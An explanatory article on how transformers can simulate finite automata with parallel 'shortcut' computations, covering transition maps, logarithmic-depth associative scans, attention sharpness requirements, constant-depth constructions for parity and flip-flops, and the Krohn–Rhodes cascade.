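# Shortcut solutions in transformers that simulate finite automata

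## What does it mean for a transformer to simulate an automaton by a shortcut?

A finite automaton is a simple model of computation with a finite set of states. It reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, and a fixed rule determines each new state from the previous state and the latest symbol. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most of today's large language models, instead processes all the symbols together, usually in far fewer layers than there are symbols. It can still often compute which state an automaton reaches after a long input, using a parallel computation that researchers call a shortcut.

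Researchers are interested in this question because of state tracking, the task of keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, point out that following chess moves, evaluating code and remembering who holds what in a story all require it. Automata let researchers study the task without language and with a known right answer for every input.

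### Semiautomata and four examples

An automaton in the textbook sense also has outputs, usually a verdict of "accept" or "reject". Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2023 and set the terms for much later work, drop the outputs and study what is left. That is a semiautomaton: a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ and a transition function δ. From a starting state q₀, the input σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on produces states by the rule

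qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

There is no other memory. Earlier symbols affect later states only through the current state.

Four semiautomata recur in this research. Parity, the smallest, has two states, 0 and 1. The symbol 1 flips the state and the symbol 0 leaves it unchanged, so the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The flip-flop is a one-bit memory with states 1 and 2. The symbols 1 and 2 set the state to their own value, and a blank symbol ⊥ changes nothing. A walk on a bounded line has positions 1 to n, with a wall at each end. The symbols L and R move the position one step left or right, and a step into a wall has no effect. The S5 task tracks the order of five objects. Each input symbol is a reordering, and the state is the current order. The task is named after the mathematical symbol for the set of all 120 reorderings of five objects.

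Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a reordering of five objects as five digits, one for each starting place. In 42315, the first digit means that the object in first place moves to fourth place, and the second digit means that the object in second place stays there. Applied to ABCDE, this reordering gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 next gives DBAEC. The single reordering 32514 also turns ABCDE into DBAEC.

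| Semiautomaton | Start | Input | State after each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Flip-flop | 1 | ⊥, 2, ⊥, ⊥, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Bounded line, four positions | 1 | L, R, R, R, R, L | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 |
| Five objects | ABCDE | 42315, 12534, 21345, 12354 | DBCAE, DBAEC, BDAEC, BDACE |

The examples differ in how much the order of the symbols matters. It does not matter for parity, which depends only on the number of 1s. For the flip-flop, nothing before the last write matters. On the line, order can matter because of the walls. Starting from position 1, LLRR ends at position 3 and LRLR at position 2, although both contain two steps each way. Starting from position 3, as Liu and colleagues note on the paper's project page, both sequences end in the same place. With five objects, order nearly always matters, and no symbol cancels the effect of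 all the earlier ones. Swapping the first two reorderings in the table changes the result from DBAEC to EBDAC.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) matches these updates to familiar programming operations. The flip-flop corresponds to overwriting a variable, modular counters such as parity to adding to a variable's current value, and the S5 task to swapping the values of two variables. The paper ranks them in that order of difficulty.

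### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. Without this positional encoding, a single attention step would treat the earlier symbols as an unordered collection. The result is one vector per position, and each layer updates all of them in two stages.

The attention stage moves information between positions. For position t, the network computes a score sₜⱼ against every position j up to and including t, based on the vectors at the two positions. It then turns the scores into weights,

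αₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / (exp(sₜ₁) + … + exp(sₜₜ)),

which are positive and add up to 1. Position t receives the average of the vectors at positions 1 to t, after a linear transformation, with these weights. If all the scores are equal, this is a plain average. If one score is far above the others, position t in effect gets a copy of the information at a single earlier position. Later positions have weight zero, so no information flows backwards from the future. A layer usually runs several of these averages, known as heads, side by side.

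The feedforward block comes next. It applies the same small network to each position's vector separately. It can compute complicated functions of that vector, but it does not move information between positions. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the full definitions and the many variants that theorists use.

Designers choose a transformer's number of layers before training. A longer input adds positions but not layers, so the depth, meaning the number of operations that must happen one after another, is the same for ten symbols as for ten thousand. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, lists parallel computation among the reasons for using attention, since an attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs a number proportional to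 the length of the sequence.

A recurrent network keeps one vector h and updates it once per symbol by hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ), where uₜ is the vector for the symbol at position t. This update has the same form as a semiautomaton's transition rule. If g can represent the transition function δ, the network can simulate the semiautomaton on inputs of any length, but it needs T sequential steps to process T symbols.

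A transformer could simulate an automaton by advancing the state one symbol per layer. Li and colleagues describe this method, in which each new state depends on the previous one, available one layer earlier. But a twelve-layer network could then process only about twelve symbols. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) base their case against purely feedforward models on this limit. Each update moves the state deeper into the stack until no layers remain. They acknowledge that some update rules avoid the limit because a long series of updates collapses into one function that a single layer can compute.

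### Simulation, and how it differs from recognition

A network simulates a semiautomaton at length T if it outputs the correct sequence of T states for every possible input of that length. A network that gets 99.9% of states right on random inputs does not simulate the semiautomaton in the sense used in the theorems.

Much of the theory of transformers deals with recognition rather than simulation. A recogniser outputs a single verdict, 1 or 0, on a whole string, and it recognises a set of strings if it outputs 1 for exactly the strings in that set. Strobl and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which the network computes a probability from its final vector at one chosen position, most often the last, and accepts the string if that probability is at least one half. Recognition is close to simulation for parity, because the last state is itself a yes-or-no verdict. The two tasks differ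 more when the automaton tracks the positions of five objects, since a verdict on whether object A has returned to first place gives little information about where the other four are.

Marking some of an automaton's states as accepting turns a simulator into a recogniser. So if a class of transformers provably cannot recognise the resulting set of strings, it cannot simulate the automaton either, provided it can do any trivial extra work needed to check whether the final state is accepting. A transformer that recognises the strings may still not simulate the automaton, because it may not produce all the intermediate states.

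### Transition maps

A parallel solution is conceivable because a symbol can stand for a function from states to states. This function, called the transition map of the symbol σ, sends each state q to δ(q, σ).

With two states, there are only four such functions. The identity leaves both states alone, and the swap exchanges them. The other two are constant functions, one sending both states to state 1 and the other sending both to state 2, in the flip-flop's numbering. Parity uses the identity for the symbol 0 and the swap for the symbol 1. The flip-flop uses the identity for ⊥ and the constant functions for its two write symbols.

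Processing several symbols in a row composes their maps. The parity input 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 gives identity, swap, swap, identity, swap. The first two swaps cancel, so the whole block has the same effect as one swap, whatever the starting state. In the flip-flop, "write 1" followed by "write 2" has the same effect as "write 2". The maps can also be written as matrices, and composing them is then matrix multiplication. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the two states of parity, the swap is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the identity has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

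The map for a block of any length belongs to a finite set called the transformation semigroup of the semiautomaton. A block of a thousand parity symbols has one of two possible effects, so describing it takes no more space than describing one symbol. Composition is also associative, so the maps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. A network can therefore compute the combined effect of symbols 501 to 1,000 without first computing the state after symbol 500. Liu and colleagues use these properties to prove that every semiautomaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of T.

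### The definition of a shortcut

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut to a semiautomaton as a sequence of networks, one for each input length T, that simulate the semiautomaton at their respective lengths with depth o(T). This means that depth divided by T tends to zero as T grows. Constant depth qualifies, as does a depth of log T or √T. A network that computes two transitions per layer does not qualify, because it still needs T/2 layers.

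For parity, there is a shortcut that anyone would think of. Instead of flipping a bit once per symbol, add up the 1s so far and take the remainder on division by 2:

qₜ = (σ₁ + … + σₜ) mod 2.

The sums for different positions do not depend on one another, so the network can compute them all in parallel. Multiplying the unweighted average over positions 1 to t by t gives the sum for position t.

Depth alone would be too weak a test, though, because a network can always have constant depth if it contains a table of all possible inputs with their answers. For parity at length 100, that table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, roughly 10³⁰. A network can use smaller tables by cutting an input of length T into √T blocks of √T symbols and looking up the effect of one block in each layer. At length 100, parity then takes ten layers, each with a table of only 1,024 entries, one for each possible block of ten bits.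 But at length 10,000, each table again needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries. For the S5 task with all 120 reorderings as symbols, a table for blocks of ten symbols already has about 6 × 10²⁰ entries.

Liu and colleagues exclude such constructions by considering only networks whose width, the number of values they compute in parallel at each position, grows at most polynomially in T and the numbers of states and symbols. Numerical precision needs a limit too, since a number with infinitely many digits could encode a table of any size. Their constructions use on the order of log T bits of precision.

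The definition doesn't require the networks for different input lengths to share any weights. One network may simulate parity at length 100 and a quite different one at length 200, and both can still be part of the same shortcut. A proof that shortcuts exist therefore doesn't prove that one network works at all lengths. Trained transformers may also handle different lengths separately. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) presents evidence that transformers trained on the S5 task learn largely separate solutions for each length.

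### The other meaning of "shortcut"

Most machine learning researchers use the word "shortcut" for something undesirable. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their standard example is an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned location and ignored shape, so its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted shape.

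A shortcut in the computational sense reduces the number of sequential steps. It can be exactly correct and need not rely on any misleading regularity. For example, counting the 1s in a string and taking the remainder after division by 2 gives the right parity for strings of every length, without flipping a bit T times. Liu and colleagues consider computational shortcuts desirable because they are fast. Both meanings of "shortcut" can still apply to the same network, because a network that has only partly learned a computational shortcut can fail in the way Geirhos and colleagues describe.

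The intended solution is easier to identify for automata than for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", but a semiautomaton's transition function determines the right answer for all inputs, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

### Kinds of generalization, and the puzzle

Suppose someone trains a transformer on parity with strings of 100 random bits, where 0 and 1 are equally likely. New strings generated the same way are in-distribution test inputs. Strings of 100 bits in which nine out of ten bits are 1s are out-of-distribution, because the training procedure would almost never have generated them, even though the semiautomaton and the length are the same. Strings of 200 bits test length generalization, which means correct output on inputs longer than any in training. They are also out-of-distribution,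 but length generalization deserves its own name because a longer input has new positions as well as new contents.

High in-distribution accuracy is weak evidence for the other two. Liu and colleagues trained on at most a million sequences of length 100, out of more than 10³⁰ possible ones. Many different functions agree on nearly everything in such a sample and disagree elsewhere. A proof that a shortcut exists shows that suitable weights can be written down, but training has to find weights from the sample, and the shortcuts it finds turn out to be brittle.

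## How can a logarithmic number of layers replace a step for every symbol?

Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that every semiautomaton has a shortcut with ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers for an input of length T, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. An input of 100 symbols therefore takes 7 layers, 1,000 symbols take 10, and 1,000,000 take 20. Each extra layer doubles the input length the network can handle. The network composes transition maps instead of advancing a state one symbol at a time, so it can work on all parts of the input at once.

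### Joining blocks of doubling length

At the start, position t holds the transition map of its own symbol. In layer l, it fetches the map held 2^(l−1) positions earlier and composes the two, applying the fetched map first. The look-back distances are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each equal to the number of symbols a map covers before that layer. Before layer 3, for example, a map covers four symbols, and the map four positions back covers the four symbols before those, so the composed map covers eight. A position too close to the start to fetch anything already holds the map for the whole input up to that point, and keeps it.

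A ball is under one of three cups in a row. The symbol a swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and b swaps those in places 2 and 3. Three digits describe each map from old places to new ones. They give the new place of a ball that starts in place 1, 2 and 3, in that order, so a is 213 and b is 132. The table is for the input a, b, a, b, a, a, b, a, with the ball starting in place 1.

| Position | Symbol | Map at the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Ball's place |
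|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 213 | 213 | 213 | 213 | 2 |
| 2 | b | 132 | 312 | 312 | 312 | 3 |
| 3 | a | 213 | 231 | 321 | 321 | 3 |
| 4 | b | 132 | 312 | 231 | 231 | 2 |
| 5 | a | 213 | 231 | 312 | 132 | 1 |
| 6 | a | 213 | 123 | 312 | 231 | 2 |
| 7 | b | 132 | 312 | 123 | 321 | 3 |
| 8 | a | 213 | 231 | 231 | 312 | 3 |

At position 8, layer 1 combines symbols 7 and 8 into the map 231. Layer 2 fetches the map for symbols 5 and 6 from position 6. Those two swaps cancel, so their map is 123 and the combined map is still 231. Layer 3 fetches the map for the first four symbols, also 231, from position 4. A ball in place 1 moves to place 2 in the first half and then to place 3 in the second half, so the first digit of the final map is 3. The starting place matters only at the end, when it selects which digit to read.

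This procedure is an associative scan, also known as a parallel prefix sum. Liu and colleagues take it from 1986 work by Hillis and Steele on parallel computing. The scan takes less time than a step-by-step method but does more work. For a million symbols, it needs only 20 rounds but makes about 19 million compositions, compared with a million updates for the step-by-step method.

The idea doesn't require attention. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) uses essentially the same divide-and-conquer strategy in a multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network. According to Liu and colleagues, the advantage of a transformer is that all positions share the same weights, so the number of parameters doesn't have to grow in proportion to T.

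### Building the scan out of attention and feedforward blocks

In Liu and colleagues' construction, each position's vector has 2|Q| + 2 numbers, where |Q| is the number of states. The first |Q| numbers encode the map of the earlier block, the next |Q| encode the map of the later block, and the last two encode the position. The three-cup example has three states, so each vector has eight numbers.

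The two position numbers are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Position t is at angle πt/T, so the T input positions fill half the circle. T padding positions in front of the input fill the other half. Each holds a map that sends every state to the starting state q₀, so that early positions also have a map to fetch.

Each layer has two attention heads. The first scores position j by γ times the cosine of the angle between positions t and j on the circle, where γ is a large constant. This score is highest at j = t, so the head copies position t's own map. In layer l, the second head rotates the circle by π2^(l−1)/T before comparing positions, so its score is highest at t − 2^(l−1). Only this angle changes from one layer to the next.

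The feedforward block then has the earlier map g and the later map f side by side, and must compute f(g(q)) for every state q. It first tests, for every pair of states q and q′, whether g(q) = q′, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then computes

max(0, f(q′) + |Q| · [g(q) = q′] − |Q|),

where the square brackets stand for the result of the test. States are numbered from 1 to |Q|, so f(q′) is never larger than |Q|. The expression equals f(q′) if the test succeeded and 0 if it failed. Adding up the results over all q′ gives f(g(q)).

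This takes a feedforward width of order |Q|², because there is one test for each pair of states. A lookup table for pairs of maps would need |Q|^(2|Q|) entries, which is 729 for three states and almost ten million for five. The S5 task has 120 possible orders, but it needs only 242 numbers per position and a feedforward width in the tens of thousands. The number of layers doesn't depend on |Q|.

### How sharp attention has to be

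Softmax attention, the weighted average that transformers use, never copies from one position exactly, because it always gives some weight to the others. If the right position's score exceeds every other score by at least m, the error in the weights is at most 2T · e^(−m), so m has to grow with log T just to keep this bound from rising as the number of positions grows.

The requirement is much harder to meet on the circle, because longer inputs place positions closer together. The margin over the nearest neighbour is γ(1 − cos(π/T)), or roughly 4.9γ/T², which is about 0.0005γ at T = 100 and 0.000005γ at T = 1,000. To compensate, Liu and colleagues set γ = 100T²(log |Q| + log T), using natural logarithms. The leaked weight then distorts the stored numbers by less than 0.1. The feedforward block only has to tell whole numbers apart, so its tests tolerate errors of up to 0.25.

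| Three states | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Sharpness γ | 5.7 million | 800 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Largest attention weights (√γ) | 2,400 | 28,000 | 39 million |

The constant 100 is larger than necessary, but changing it would not remove the factor T², which comes from the circle. This factor is not a problem for the theorem, which allows a new network for each length. Training, however, produces one set of weights that has to work for every length. In a network built for T = 100, position 201 would also fall on the same point of the circle as position 1.

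Leaking attention weight is a problem beyond this construction. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores is at most δ, no position among n can receive more than e^δ/n of the weight. With fixed parameters and bounded inputs, δ is bounded, so the most weight a head can give any one position approaches zero as n grows. They also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was concentrated on the right item at those sizes but spread out as they kept doubling the set.

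How soon this happens depends on the gap δ. On a file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. A head with that gap can give at most about 7 per cent of its weight to any one token. The model's widest gap was 14.78, for which the bound doesn't limit the weight until the input exceeds about 2.6 million tokens. So the theorem proves that failure is certain on long enough inputs, but not that a particular head will fail at a practical length.

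Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, reduce the required sharpness by replacing the circle with binary position numbers, one coordinate per digit. Two different positions differ in at least one digit, so the distance between neighbours no longer shrinks as the input grows. Their transformer still uses a logarithmic number of layers to recognise the strings that an automaton accepts, but its attention weights grow more slowly than log T. Its width grows with log T to make room for the digits. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for their constructions on inputs of up to about 10³⁸ symbols.

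Growth proportional to T² is therefore a defect of one way of encoding positions, but slower growth is still needed to outweigh more competitors. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) explains that a softmax network that imitates exact selection at every length must make some compromise, such as sharpening its attention as inputs grow, using unbounded position encodings, rounding its numbers, or accepting a shrinking margin between yes and no. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a sharpness tuned for tables of 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, and one tuned for 32 cards failed at 256 and above. A sharpness that rose with the logarithm of the number of competitors worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

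### One description for all lengths

The separate network for each length is also the main weakness that Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, find in the original theorem. They add that it assumes special position encodings and leaves out residual connections, the standard arrangement in which each stage adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Their own theorem describes a single network for all lengths. It runs the same block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times on an input of length n, then nine final layers. Only the number of repetitions depends on the input. (Trained networks that repeat layers in this way, called looped networks, come up later.)

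The network builds a binary tree over the input. All positions start active. In each round, every active position composes its map with that of the previous active position, and then every second active position drops out. The repeated block has the same weights in every round and no indication of which round it is in, so each position has to recompute whether it stays active. It does this by counting the active positions up to and including itself and checking whether the count is even, which takes most of the block's eight layers. A marker at the end of the input collects the leftover segments when the length is not a power of two. A final lookup then checks whether the combined map leads from the starting state to an accepting one.

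If the designers build a separate network for each input length, they can hard-code each layer's round number, which reduces the number of layers to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5.

| Layers needed | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, one network for all lengths | 65 | 89 | 169 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, one network per length | 33 | 45 | 85 |

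By the count in the last row, a 32-layer network can handle 64 symbols and an 80-layer network 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which each need one more layer than that.)

The network recognises strings but does not simulate the automaton. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention selects the highest-scoring positions exactly and that precision grows with log n. A single set of weights works for all lengths in their model because the model leaves out the attention that a real softmax gives to lower-scoring positions.

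They also checked whether training follows the same law. The task was a version of the S5 task with only the 60 even reorderings, meaning those that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 symbols, and recorded the furthest position at which accuracy was at least 95 per cent. The best runs followed the line

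depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

with a close fit (r² = 0.93). Doubling the length thus cost about five extra layers, a little more than the four in the theory. Width helped far less. With the depth fixed at six, doubling the width gained only about seven symbols.

This is good evidence that the input length a network can handle grows with its depth at roughly the predicted rate. It is weaker evidence about the method, because a curve of the right shape doesn't show that the networks carry out a scan. Researchers have had to look inside trained networks to find out whether they do. A logarithmic number of layers also isn't always the minimum, since many automata, including parity, have solutions whose depth doesn't grow with input length.

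### Weighted automata and trees

The scan needs only an associative operation, so it extends beyond finite sets of states. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues, 2024) applies it to weighted automata. A weighted automaton with n states keeps a list of n real numbers and, at each symbol, multiplies the list by that symbol's matrix. Hidden Markov models, a standard statistical tool for sequences, are a special case. A weighted automaton with two states can also count zeros. Its list is (number of zeros so far, 1). The symbol 0 adds the second entry to the first, and the symbol 1 changes nothing.

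Matrix multiplication is associative, so log₂ T layers are again enough. The maps take more space, though. An ordinary transition map is a list of |Q| numbers, whereas a matrix has n², so each position needs 2n² + 2 numbers. Exact simulation also requires exact selection and a special layer that multiplies two inputs. A standard transformer can only approximate the result, though to any desired accuracy. Errors are harder to control than with a semiautomaton because the correct values can be any real numbers, so a small error looks the same as a genuine difference. The bound on the total error can multiply at every layer, so the attention and feedforward blocks have to be accurate enough from the beginning.

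Rizvi and colleagues also study automata that process trees, such as the nested brackets of an arithmetic expression, from the leaves upwards. Their transformer handles one level of the tree per layer. This is a shortcut for a balanced tree, which has on the order of log T levels. A tree that branches only along one side takes about T layers, even though it is effectively a sequence, which the ordinary scan could process in log₂ T layers. They leave open whether one construction can provide a shortcut for every tree shape.

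*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that a logarithmic number of repeated layers, given enough blank padding symbols to work on, can decide whether a string belongs to any given context-free language, meaning one with nested structure. The algorithm works with trees that have a piece missing. Such a tree acts as a transition map, since it determines the result once the piece is filled in. Logarithmically many layers are enough because the algorithm can cut a tree of any shape into pieces of roughly equal size. The network may need up to the order of n⁶ padding symbols for an input of n symbols, and n⁶ is a trillion when n is 100.

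Rizvi and colleagues tested whether training finds the shortcut for weighted automata, using ten automata from Pautomac, a collection made for a machine learning competition. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on sequences of length 64, for which the theory gives log₂ 64 = 6 layers. The target was a mean squared error below 0.001 in the best of ten runs.

| Fewest layers that reached the target | Automata, by Pautomac number (states) |
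|---|---|
| 2 | 14 (15), 38 (14) |
| 6 | 12 (12), 20 (11) |
| 8 | 4 (12), 31 (12) |
| None up to 10 | 30 (9), 33 (13), 39 (6), 45 (14) |

Six of the ten reached the target, but only two did so at the predicted six layers. The grouping also depends on the exact target. Automaton 38 had an error of 0.00106 with two layers, just above the target, and passed clearly with four. Automaton 31 missed the target by a similar margin with six layers.

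In a second test, transformers learned to count zeros in inputs of length T = 16, 32 and 64. The error dropped steeply as layers were added and levelled off near log₂ T layers. This seemed to fit the theory better than the first test did, but a running count, like parity, doesn't require a scan, so where the error levelled off is weak evidence of the method the networks had learned.

The mixed results with Pautomac don't contradict the theorem, which shows only that six layers are enough for a suitably wide network. The trained networks had 64 numbers per position. The construction needs 74 for the smallest automaton in the test and 452 for the largest, so none of these networks was wide enough to implement it as written. Some of the failures also seem to come from training. For automaton 33, the error was lowest with four layers, at 0.0012, and rose to 0.017 with eight.

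## Which automata can be simulated with a fixed number of layers?

One layer is enough to simulate the flip-flop, and parity on inputs of any length. Liu and colleagues prove that networks for counting and memory can be combined to simulate any solvable automaton, a large class, with a fixed number of layers. They also prove that no other automaton can be simulated this way unless two classes of Boolean circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same. Both results depend on how many bits the network uses for its numbers and on how its attention works.

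### Parity: count first, then look up the answer

The counting shortcut for parity fits into one layer because attention can count the 1s and the feedforward block can take the remainder modulo 2. But with equal attention scores, position t receives only the average of the first t inputs, which doesn't determine parity by itself. For the input 0, 1, 1, 0, positions 2 and 4 both receive 1/2, but the count is one at position 2 and two at position 4, so the correct outputs differ.

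The cause is the factor 1/t in the average, which changes with position. Liu and colleagues remove it by putting a padding token in front of the input. Real symbols all get a score of 0, and the padding token gets a score of log(2T − t) when position t attends to it. After exponentiation, the padding contributes 2T − t and the t real symbols contribute 1 each, so the total is 2T at every position and each real symbol has weight 1/(2T). The padding token has the value 0, so its weight adds nothing to the sum. With T = 5, the five positions receive 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which is the count divided by ten.

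The feedforward block still has to turn 0.1 into 1, 0.2 into 0, 0.3 into 1 and so on. Its units compute max(0, ax + b), so its output plotted against the count is a line with a limited number of bends. Parity changes each time the count goes up by one, so the number of bends has to grow with T. Liu and colleagues use four units for each possible value of the sum, which together form a bump that is 1 near that value and 0 near all the others. This takes up to 4nT units for a counter modulo n. For parity (n = 2), that is up to 800 units at T = 100 and 8,000 at T = 1,000.

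The definition of a shortcut allows this lookup table because its size grows only in proportion to T. A few units that compute a sine instead of max(0, x) would replace the whole table, since a sine repeats. With max(0, x) units, a trained network may never learn the entries for counts that were rare in training.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* removes the growing table in another way, at the price of more layers. Its counter works modulo any prime p. For each possible symbol r, one head counts how often r has occurred so far. Seven further layers reduce each of these counts modulo p, using a division procedure from Merrill and Sabharwal. The final state is then

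(1 · (c₁ mod p) + 2 · (c₂ mod p) + … + (p − 1) · (c₍ₚ₋₁₎ mod p)) mod p,

where cᵣ is the count for symbol r. All the numbers in this expression are small whatever the length of the input, so the last table has a fixed size. The eight-layer network uses the same weights at every length, though it needs an idealised form of attention.

A single layer can run several modular counters in parallel. It can therefore simulate any automaton in which every symbol permutes the states and the order of the symbols doesn't affect the final state, because such an automaton is equivalent to a set of independent modular counters.

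### The flip-flop: attend to the latest write

For the flip-flop, the network has to find the most recent symbol that isn't blank. Liu and colleagues give position j the score

c · (j/T − bⱼ),

where bⱼ is 1 if the symbol at position j is blank and 0 if it is a write. Every write then has a positive score, every blank has a score of zero or less, and later writes score higher than earlier ones.

For the input ⊥, 2, ⊥, ⊥, 1 with T = 5, the scores of positions 1 to 4 from position 4 are −0.8c, 0.4c, −0.4c and −0.2c. Position 2 has the highest score, so position 4 receives the value 2. Before the first write, all available symbols are blanks. Blanks carry the starting state as their value, so the answer is right wherever the attention goes.

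The constant c must be large enough to separate the best score clearly from the others. The gap between the two best scores is at least c/T, and Liu and colleagues set c = T log(16|Q|T), which limits the error to 1/8. For two states, c is about 800 at T = 100 and about 10,000 at T = 1,000. It grows roughly in proportion to T, compared with T² for the logarithmic scan. The feedforward block only rounds the result to the nearest state, so its width of 4|Q| doesn't depend on T.

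The counter network spreads its attention evenly across positions, while the flip-flop network concentrates it on one position. Constant-depth shortcuts for more complicated automata need both kinds of attention.

### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of flip-flops and simple groups can simulate any finite semiautomaton, a result now called the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. A group here is a collection of transition maps that permute the states, and it includes the identity and all compositions and inverses of its members. Some groups break down into smaller ones, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and those that don't are called simple. The cascade needs only simple groups that already occur in some form within the semiautomaton's own transformation semigroup.

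A cascade is a sequence of component automata in which each component reads the input symbol and the states of all the components before it. A fixed rule translates the states of all the components into the state of the original automaton. Because no component depends on a later one, a transformer can compute the first component's states at all T positions, then use them as input for the second, and so on. The number of components depends on the automaton but not on the length of the input.

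The theorem sorts automata by the components they need.

| Class | Components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Registers that accept only one write | Has the symbol *a* occurred yet? |
| Aperiodic | Flip-flops | Flip-flop, walk on a bounded line |
| Solvable | Flip-flops and counters modulo a prime | Parity |
| All finite automata | Flip-flops and any simple groups | S5 task |

Each class contains the ones above it. In an r-trivial automaton, once further symbols change the combined effect of the input, no later symbols can restore the earlier effect. The flip-flop isn't r-trivial, because after "write 2" replaces the effect of "write 1", another "write 1" restores it. In an aperiodic automaton, repeating the same block of symbols eventually stops changing the state. For example, a walker who keeps stepping right reaches the wall and stays there. Parity isn't aperiodic, because each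 repeated 1 flips the state again.

### A token on a ring

Liu and colleagues use a car on a circular road to explain the cascade for groups. In a small version, a token sits on a ring of places numbered 0 to 3 and faces in one of the two directions. The symbol "advance" moves the token one place in the direction it faces, and "reverse" turns it around. Counting the symbols is not enough to find where the token ends up, because their order matters. If the token starts at place 0 facing place 1, "advance, reverse" leaves it at place 1, but "reverse, advance" leaves it at place 3.

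Two counters in a cascade solve the problem. The first tracks whether the number of "reverse" symbols so far is even or odd, which gives the direction at every position. The second counts modulo 4, adding 1 for an advance in the original direction and subtracting 1 for an advance in the opposite direction.

| Position | Symbol | Direction | Signed move | Sum of moves | Place (sum mod 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
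| 1 | advance | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | reverse | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | advance | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | advance | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Once the directions are known, the order of the signed moves no longer matters, so the second counter can add them in parallel. Liu and colleagues' general recipe for combining counters this way uses four layers: one for the first counter, one to convert the moves, one for the second counter, and one to convert the result back into the original terms. The same recipe works for the three cups from the previous section, with a counter modulo 3 instead of modulo 4. Four layers can therefore follow the ball through any number of swaps, while the scan needs 20 layers for a million swaps.

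Some groups can't be split this way. The smallest example is the eight-element quaternion group. For such groups, Liu and colleagues run several copies of the second component in parallel and use the first component to exchange them. This makes the network wider but not deeper.

A network can repeat these steps to handle any solvable group, meaning one that breaks down into modular counters. The group of 24 reorderings of four objects breaks down into three counters modulo 2 and one modulo 3 (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24). Liu and colleagues bound the depth for a solvable group with |G| elements at 3 log₂|G|, so the reorderings of four objects need at most 13 layers.

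The last step is to combine groups with memory. Consider a counter modulo 4 with an extra symbol that resets it to 0. A running total that ignores the resets is easy to compute. If that total is 7 at the current position and was 5 at the latest reset, the counter is at 2. An attention head finds the latest reset, as it finds the latest write for the flip-flop, and copies the total from there. The feedforward block subtracts it from the current total. For groups in which order matters, the block composes with an inverse map instead of subtracting.

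### What the general construction costs

Liu and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that every solvable semiautomaton has a shortcut whose depth doesn't depend on T. The depth is of order |Q|² log |Q|, because the cascade has at most |Q| levels, components on the same level run in parallel, and each component uses at most on the order of |Q| log |Q| layers.

The width is a much bigger problem. A cascade can have up to 2^|Q| components, and the feedforward blocks between levels use a lookup table for all the combinations of states that the components can be in. The resulting width is

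|Q|^O(2^|Q|) + 2^O(|Q| log |Q|) · T.

The first term grows doubly exponentially in the number of states. For four states, |Q|^(2^|Q|) is 4¹⁶, or more than four billion. The second term comes from the counters' tables.

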